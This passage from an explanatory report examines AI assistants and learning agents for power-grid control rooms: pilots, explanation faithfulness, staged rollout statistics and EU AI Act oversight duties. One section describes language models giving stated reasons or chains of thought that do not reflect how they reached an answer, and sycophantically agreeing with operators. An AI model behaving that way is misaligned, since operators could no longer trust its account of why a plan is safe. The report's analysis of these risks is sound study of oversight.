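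A simulated number can also differ from the real value on the grid. The prototype divides the measured total demand equally among the 20 loads in its grid model. If demand were 6,000 MW, a load in Athens and one in a thinly populated area would each get 300 MW, so the calculated line loadings could be far from the real ones. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes connecting language models to transmission companies' own study tools, with checkpoints for human approval. That should give more realistic results if the companies keep their grid models up to date.

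### eGridGPT: a large design and a small test

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious design from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The assistant would recommend actions as well as answer questions. A language model would draft suggestions from the operator's question and live grid data, and a digital twin of the grid would simulate them before the operator saw any. She could then add a scenario, such as a failed communication link. After more simulations, the software would remove any suggestion that might cause serious disruption, and she would choose from the rest.

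This filtering would protect her from plans that fail in simulation, but it could leave her wondering why a plan she expected is missing. The software may have rejected it for a good reason or never considered it, and she would need to know which.

Most of this is a proposal. In Choi and colleagues' one reported test, the language model matched equipment names between a control-room grid model and a planning model. It finished within minutes, while staff take weeks, and a simulation based on the matched names closely resembled one from the control-room model. Matching names is useful, and it might have helped the engineer who had to translate ACAT's bus numbers. But Choi and colleagues give no error rate for the matching, and the test involved no operating decisions.

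*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 presentation by Kroposki, shows how a conversation about alarms might go. The operator asks the assistant to check the alarms and run simulations. The assistant reports that many lines are down and measurements have stopped arriving, and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, and offers to rerun the power-flow calculation and change generation. The operator can answer each offer with yes or no. Finally, the assistant warns of a possible energy emergency and cites the relevant NERC procedure, EOP-011.

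The citation helps because the operator can open the procedure and check what it requires. But if measurements have stopped arriving, the reported overloads may come from old data. She needs to see how old the measurements are before she agrees to change generation, and a yes-or-no question doesn't encourage her to look.

Kroposki lists fully automating the link between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step. In a June 2026 presentation, *Control Room of the Future*, Choi showed an alarm dashboard that runs on a local AI model, so grid data can stay within the company. He listed accuracy, extreme situations outside the AI's training, and a lack of training data as remaining obstacles. Neither presentation includes results from operators using these systems.

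### Pilots in California and the Genesis Mission

CAISO's assistant, Genie, is further along. Its maker, the software company OATI, first met with more than 200 CAISO staff, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. In July 2025, CAISO staff were testing four parts of it separately, including one that picks out keywords in outage requests and one that finds similar past outages. GovTech reported that CAISO would set the criteria for success, starting with whether staff spent less time reviewing outages.

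Genie is now in regular use, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an OATI executive's account of a 2026 conference panel. CAISO receives more than 700 new outage requests a day for the western region it oversees, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Staff can find a procedure in seconds instead of minutes, and the answers include citations.

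These are useful gains, but Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours Genie saves, which CAISO had planned to measure first. He also doesn't report how many problems Genie misses or how often reviewers overrule it. Forty hours for 700 requests is about 3.4 minutes each, so a reviewer who spent two minutes checking Genie's analysis would use more than half the time she previously had for the whole request.

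When asked how to test for missed events, the panel suggested comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. That defence works only if reviewers still examine requests that Genie hasn't flagged. They at least have more time than an operator facing an overload, because much of the review happens before the outage begins.

The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up research, includes several grid projects at earlier stages. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an assistant that runs established grid software in response to typed requests. Argonne reports consistently correct results from tests on standard grid models using several language models, but gives no error rates and mentions no trial with operators.

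In February 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) described a proposed national AI platform that grid operators would test after researchers had trained it. In July, the laboratory announced first-phase funding for a project on AI for planning and operating power systems (PNNL, 2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a model for simulating grid expansion, which is a planning tool rather than an assistant for operators.

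### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

If an operator asks an assistant why it recommended a plan, the language model writes more text. It has learned what sensible explanations look like, but its answer may not describe how it arrived at the plan. An explanation can be correct about the grid and still give the wrong reason for the recommendation.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, states that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It may still seem a more reliable record because the answer can depend on it.

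The paper describes a way to test whether a stated reason was decisive, which engineers could use on a grid assistant. Suppose the assistant recommends opening a coupler and gives the outage of line D as the decisive reason. The engineers repeat the request with line D back in service and everything else unchanged. If the assistant still recommends opening the coupler, the outage wasn't decisive.

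Two other papers from 2026 examine how the mismatch arises. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* studies answers that a model has already settled on before it writes its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* looks at differences between what models write in their reasoning and in their answers. The second paper also cites a 2025 post in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". Engineers may therefore find it useful for tracing errors, but operators shouldn't treat it as proof that a plan is safe. None of this research tested grid assistants.

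Some designs avoid part of the problem by leaving the decision to conventional software. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimisation program decides which grid sensors to restore after a disaster, and a language model explains the plan. The researchers compared the model's explanations with human-written ones over eight rounds and found no invented sensor numbers, locations or budgets. Eight rounds is a small sample, so the true share of explanations with such errors could still be as high as 37%. The human explanations were also based on the same program's output, so the comparison shows that the model described the output sensibly but doesn't test whether the plan was good.

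A simulation or a cited procedure gives an operator better grounds for trust because she can check it without relying on the language model. She can rerun the simulation in her own system, or open the procedure and see whether it applies. The simulation can still mislead her if the grid model is wrong, and so can the procedure if it is out of date, but she has ways to find that out.

### Better questions or easier agreement?

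The best argument for dialogue is that operators could ask why the tool didn't choose their own plan. GridOptions doesn't offer this, but with an assistant connected to a simulator, an operator could ask why she shouldn't open the coupler at the next substation instead. The assistant could run the study and report that opening it would overload a transformer. The answer would be useful even if badly written, because the reason comes from the simulation.

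The Greek prototype can simulate the loss of a line, but it doesn't yet have a tool for splitting a busbar or changing generation. It does make simple requests easier. Mylonas and colleagues count five to eight steps to get a result from the ordinary dashboard and one with the prototype. But they count typing a whole question as one step, so the comparison doesn't show how much time an operator would save.

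The argument against dialogue is that an assistant can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. In the used-car experiment, written explanations made people accept more correct advice but didn't help them reject wrong advice. Conversation may add the problem of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithful models' reasoning is, cites research on this tendency. An operator who asks why it is safe to wait, when she should ask whether it is safe, may get a list of reasons for waiting.

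Both arguments are plausible, and a limited search found no study with grid operators that shows which is right. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare people working in a simulated control room with and without the assistant. They want to measure speed, errors, whether trust matches the assistant's reliability, and whether operators notice answers that come from the wrong data.

That study could show whether the assistant helps overall, but not whether its fluent wording affects operators' judgement. To test the wording, the researchers would need a third group that sees the same simulation results and sources without the written answer. If this group caught more errors, the wording would be part of the problem. The researchers would also have to plant errors, because the prototype's natural error rate of 3.5% is too low.

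## How do shadow operation and staged rollout build trust?

A transmission company can limit the harm from a tool's errors by introducing the tool in stages. The tool's advice affects nothing at first and gains a little influence at each later stage. In shadow operation, one of the early stages, the tool runs on live data, but its output controls nothing and operators don't use it in their decisions.

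### Five stages

The thresholds in this table are examples for a tool that proposes switching plans. A company would have to choose its own, and define "harmful recommendation" before counting any. Here the term means a plan that would leave the grid less secure than doing nothing.

| Stage | Evidence it yields | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether the advice would have worked on known days, including rare ones | 300 cases from different days, many of them difficult, include no harmful recommendation | Any recommendation is harmful (engineers revise the tool and start again with new cases) |
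| Shadow operation on live data | Whether the tool also copes with late, missing and faulty data | A year passes, including the maintenance season, with no harmful recommendation | A simulation shows that a plan would have done harm, or the tool used old data without a warning |
| Visible advice, which operators carry out themselves | Which plans operators accept, change or reject, and how long they take | Operators also accept no more than 5 of 100 planted errors in a simulator | An operator carries out a plan that a study would have shown to be unsafe |
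| Software carries out a plan after the operator approves it | Whether the real grid responds as predicted | Line loadings stay within 3 percentage points of the prediction in 100 actions | An action causes an overload, or operators approve plans faster than they could read them |
| Limited automatic action | Whether the tool is safe when nobody approves each action | The tool works for a year in one area before the company adds a second | The tool breaches a limit (operators take over and approve each action again) |

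Before the rollout begins, the company should write down which failures would send the tool back to an earlier stage, because people who have spent two years on a tool will be tempted to explain away its first serious failure. A rollback can also be partial. If the tool's plans fail only when two lines are out for maintenance, the company can hide the plans on those days and keep showing them on others.

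### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose a fraction *p* of a tool's recommendations are harmful. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

***p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%. (The earlier calculation for eight operators gave both ends of an interval and left only 2.5% at the upper end, so it produced slightly higher limits.)

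Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often the tool gives advice. It would mean three or four harmful recommendations a year from a tool that gives one recommendation a day, and almost three a day from a tool that gives one every five minutes. To show that the more frequent tool makes no more than one harmful recommendation a year, the company would need about 315,000 cases without a harmful recommendation.

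A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% after 300 cases. The company would then need 474 cases in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. It should decide in advance how long the trial will last, because extending it until the results look good gives a bad tool more chances to pass.

### Why quiet weeks count for little

A tool that gives advice every five minutes produces 300 recommendations in 25 hours. Those aren't 300 independent cases, because the grid at 10:05 is nearly the same as at 10:00. If the tool's advice is correct at 10:00, it will probably be correct at 10:05 too.

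Four weeks of such advice contain 8,064 recommendations. If failures on the same day correlate at 0.9, these are equivalent to about 31 independent cases, by the formula used earlier for repeated decisions by one operator. The upper bound is then roughly 10%, rather than the 0.04% (3/8,064) obtained by treating every recommendation as independent. The true bound may be higher still, since the weather and the maintenance plan often stay much the same for days.

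Even a set of independent cases can miss the conditions in which a tool fails. Suppose a tool never fails in ordinary conditions but gives harmful advice in one stressed case out of five, and stressed cases make up 1% of the total. It has a 55% chance of getting through 300 random cases without a failure. If engineers instead replay 30 stressed cases from different years, its chance of getting through without a failure is about 0.1%. Replay is therefore useful even after a long period of shadow operation, because engineers can choose storms and outages of kinds that didn't occur during that period.

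### Scoring advice that nobody took

In shadow operation, nobody carries out the tool's plans, so measurements from the real grid can't show whether those plans would have worked. Suppose the tool proposes opening a coupler at 10:00 because it predicts that a line will overload at noon. The operator, who can't see the proposal, orders redispatch at 10:30, and the line reaches only 90% of its limit. The measurement shows that redispatch was sufficient, but not whether opening the coupler would have been.

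Engineers have to simulate the alternatives. They start from the grid as it was at 10:00 and add the wind and demand that actually followed. Then they calculate the loadings up to noon with the tool's plan, with the operator's redispatch, and with no action. If the line would have reached 110% with no action, the warning was right. For a plan with several steps, the simulation has to continue from the state that the tool's first step would have produced, because the real grid never entered that state.

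This is only as good as the grid model, so the engineers should use corrected switch positions, which they often have by the next day.

Ignoring the operator's actions can also make the tool itself less accurate. In *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics*, Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026) warn that if operators prevent every overload on a local distribution grid, a congestion-forecasting model trained on the resulting measurements may learn that overloads don't occur. It could then fail to predict them until one damages equipment. Engineers therefore have to replace those measurements with estimates of what the load would have been if the operator hadn't acted.

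### What changes when operators see the advice

A good shadow record can justify trust in a tool's plans, but it can't show what operators will do with them. Imagine 100 cases in which engineers compare the hidden advice with the operators' own decisions:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 90 | 7 |
| Tool wrong | 2 | 1 |

The tool is right 97 times and the operators 92 times. Once operators can see the advice, they could get anywhere from 90 cases right, if they always chose the worse of the two answers, to 99, if they always chose the better one. The shadow trial does not show where in this range they will end up.

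They could even do worse than 90 if the advice changes how they look for problems. In the life-support experiment, students were more likely to get the last fault wrong with the aid than without it. A shadow trial would have recorded the aid's error but not its effect on the students.

Operators also can't build trust on a record they never see. Before making the advice visible, a company could review the shadow results with its operators, especially the cases where the tool was wrong. Showing them only the successes might make them less careful, since an early failure seemed to help the life-support students catch a later one.

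After shadow operation, the company could show operators the advice on randomly chosen days and hide it on the others. Comparing the two sets of days would show whether operators decide better with the tool. A comparison with the previous year can't show this reliably because the grid and the weather will have changed too.

### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

Grid Mind, a learning agent that regulates voltage by changing generator settings, has progressed from a small simulated grid to live data in a control room. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in tens of thousands of simulated scenarios on a grid with 14 busbars.

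In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, Thayer and Overbye (2020) found that two fixed sets of generator settings worked in every scenario of the experiment. Voltage never fell too low on this grid, even with all demand at 120% of normal, and three generators started with settings above the permitted maximum. The scenarios differed in demand but posed almost the same problem each time, so the many successes are weaker evidence than the 3/*n* rule would suggest.

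The developers later installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, in eastern China. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, the prototype exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and produces an action in under 20 milliseconds. The paper's abstract reports numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, but gives no start date for the prototype and no results from carrying out its actions.

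*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports test results for related agents. Of 10,433 snapshots recorded at the Jiangsu control centre between January and March 2020, 1,000 were kept for testing. A simulator calculated whether new generator settings would remove every voltage and line-flow violation.

| Method | Unsolved test cases, out of 1,000 | Average steps to solve a case |
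|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 12.0 |
| Learning agent, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Learning agent, without randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Model that imitates successful actions | 21 | 1 |

Random settings left the fewest cases unsolved because the simulator allowed up to 1,000 attempts, which nobody would make on a real grid, while the trained models needed far fewer. Zhou and colleagues let operators use their engineering judgement to choose between the agent that solves slightly more cases and the one that needs a single step. The table doesn't show whether the agent made the violation worse in the unsolved cases or only failed to remove it, so an unsolved case isn't necessarily harmful.

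The test cases also weren't independent of the training cases. If the snapshots were evenly spaced, they were about 13 minutes apart. Zhou and colleagues split them at random, so about 99% of the test snapshots had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The agents were therefore tested on cases very similar to those they were trained on, and all the data came from a single winter. A test on data from the following summer would have been harder and more informative.

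These results all belong to the first two stages. They give engineers some reason to continue, but they don't show whether Jiangsu's operators trusted the agent or followed its advice. In 2025, Marchesini and colleagues still found that existing learning methods struggle with the complex dynamics and hard physical limits of real grids. Their benchmark covers switching and redispatch rather than this kind of voltage control, so it doesn't show that Grid Mind failed.

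### Other rollouts, and tools that stall

Rollouts in 2025 and 2026 have also produced few results about operators. CAISO's outage assistant, GridOptions and Britain's solar forecasts have all reached the stage where operators can see the advice.

PJM, which coordinates a large grid in the eastern United States, has tried several uses of AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential but that companies won't realise it overnight. It treats both deploying AI and keeping it in use over the long term as part of the task. The smarter E's description of an industry panel, *What Does It Take for a Grid Operator to Trust AI* (2026), argues that trust requires real deployment, transparent validation and clear human oversight as well as accurate models. That is sensible, but the description contains no results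 from deployed systems.

A search found no documented case of a transmission company withdrawing a machine-learning tool from its control room. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies have little reason to publicise a failed pilot. Wilden reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities, so some tools probably stall at an early stage without announcement.

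This silence makes it harder for other companies to learn. A report that a tool passed its shadow trial and then failed because operators ignored it would be more useful than another simulation result.

### What the rules require

In North America, NERC published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. The paper is guidance that companies don't have to follow, but NERC's mandatory standards apply whatever software they use. For example, a company that used a machine-learning model in its security assessments would still have to complete them on time.

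The European Union's AI Act has binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, developers must make such a system transparent enough for the companies using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Human oversight is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
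- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Operators already have most of these powers over a tool that only gives advice. Awareness of automation bias is harder to ensure, and it may not help much, since a general warning didn't protect many of the life-support students. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for making providers responsible for this awareness, because that doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the context includes how many other tasks an operator has to handle at the same time, which the transmission company controls.

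The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Network operators must already take measures to promote their employees' AI literacy. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

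Many grid tools may never count as high-risk. The system must be a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of the electricity supply, and the company using it must be an officially designated critical entity. The amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a safety function by the purpose the provider intends, and excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation. Draft guidelines from the European Commission give examples:

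| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or grid stability | High-risk |
| Forecasts demand, while other systems handle safety | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision | Not high-risk, although errors could affect grid stability |
| Warns the control room of an impending outage, as one precaution among several | Not high-risk |
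| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | Not high-risk |

The first and last rows are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks an anomaly is usually deciding something about the grid. The guidelines may become clearer. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, the draft is dated 19 May 2026 and is non-binding, and a final version is expected by the end of the year.

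None of these examples recommends switching plans. The draft excludes the outage warning partly because it doesn't act by itself and only adds to the operator's options. The same could apply to a tool like GridOptions, but Bayern Innovativ counts systems for switching operations among the safety components. A tool that switches equipment automatically to prevent overloads would fit the definition better than one that only makes suggestions, so moving to the last stage of a rollout could change a tool's legal status.

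### Testing again after every change

A tool that has passed every stage can become unreliable when its data, its model or the grid changes. Kok and colleagues argue that engineers can't validate a congestion forecast once and for all. If the weather forecast contains higher wind speeds than the training data, the model may be unable to predict whether wind farms will produce a lot of power or shut down. A new solar park can cause a similar problem. Even repairing a faulty sensor may make the model less accurate if it was trained on the faulty readings.

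They recommend continuously monitoring the input data and comparing them with the training data. They also want results broken down by season, weather and type of location, and a search for small changes in the inputs that produce large errors. In a control room, a warning that current inputs are unlike the training data could also send the tool back to shadow operation until conditions return to normal.

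Frequent retraining limits how much evidence each version of a tool can collect. The Jiangsu prototype, for instance, receives periodic online training. If a company retrains a tool every month and each day provides about one independent case, no version collects more than about 30 cases. By the 3/*n* rule, a version with no failures in 30 cases could still have a failure rate as high as 10%.

Engineers can also use replay to check each new version by running it on a fixed set of past cases, including every known failure. If the new version gives the same advice as the old one in 290 of 300 cases, they can concentrate on the ten differences. They must also add new cases, or they may gradually tune the tool to the fixed set. After a change to the grid, they have to simulate all 300 again, because advice that was safe before a new line entered service may no longer be safe.

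Operators also need to know about these changes. An operator may have learned over a year that a tool does badly when line D is out. If an update fixes that weakness and creates another, her trust no longer matches the tool's reliability. She could get a short note at shift handover on which version is running and where its advice now differs.

Test facilities could do some of this work away from the live grid. Dognini's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition* describes AI-EFFECT, a European project with test sites in Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Germany. The Dutch site, at Delft University of Technology, is working with TenneT to extend a simulated control room for testing AI for congestion management. It plans to run stress tests with digital twins and artificial grid data, and to support studies of how people and AI work together in control rooms. Researchers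 could plant errors there before operators see a tool's advice on a real shift.

Kok and colleagues work on GridData, a separate European project that is developing a common method for testing grid software. They write that the AI Act may require an independent body to validate such software, and suggest that national measurement institutes could do it. The project plans to publish its full test reports by May 2028, about five months after the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.
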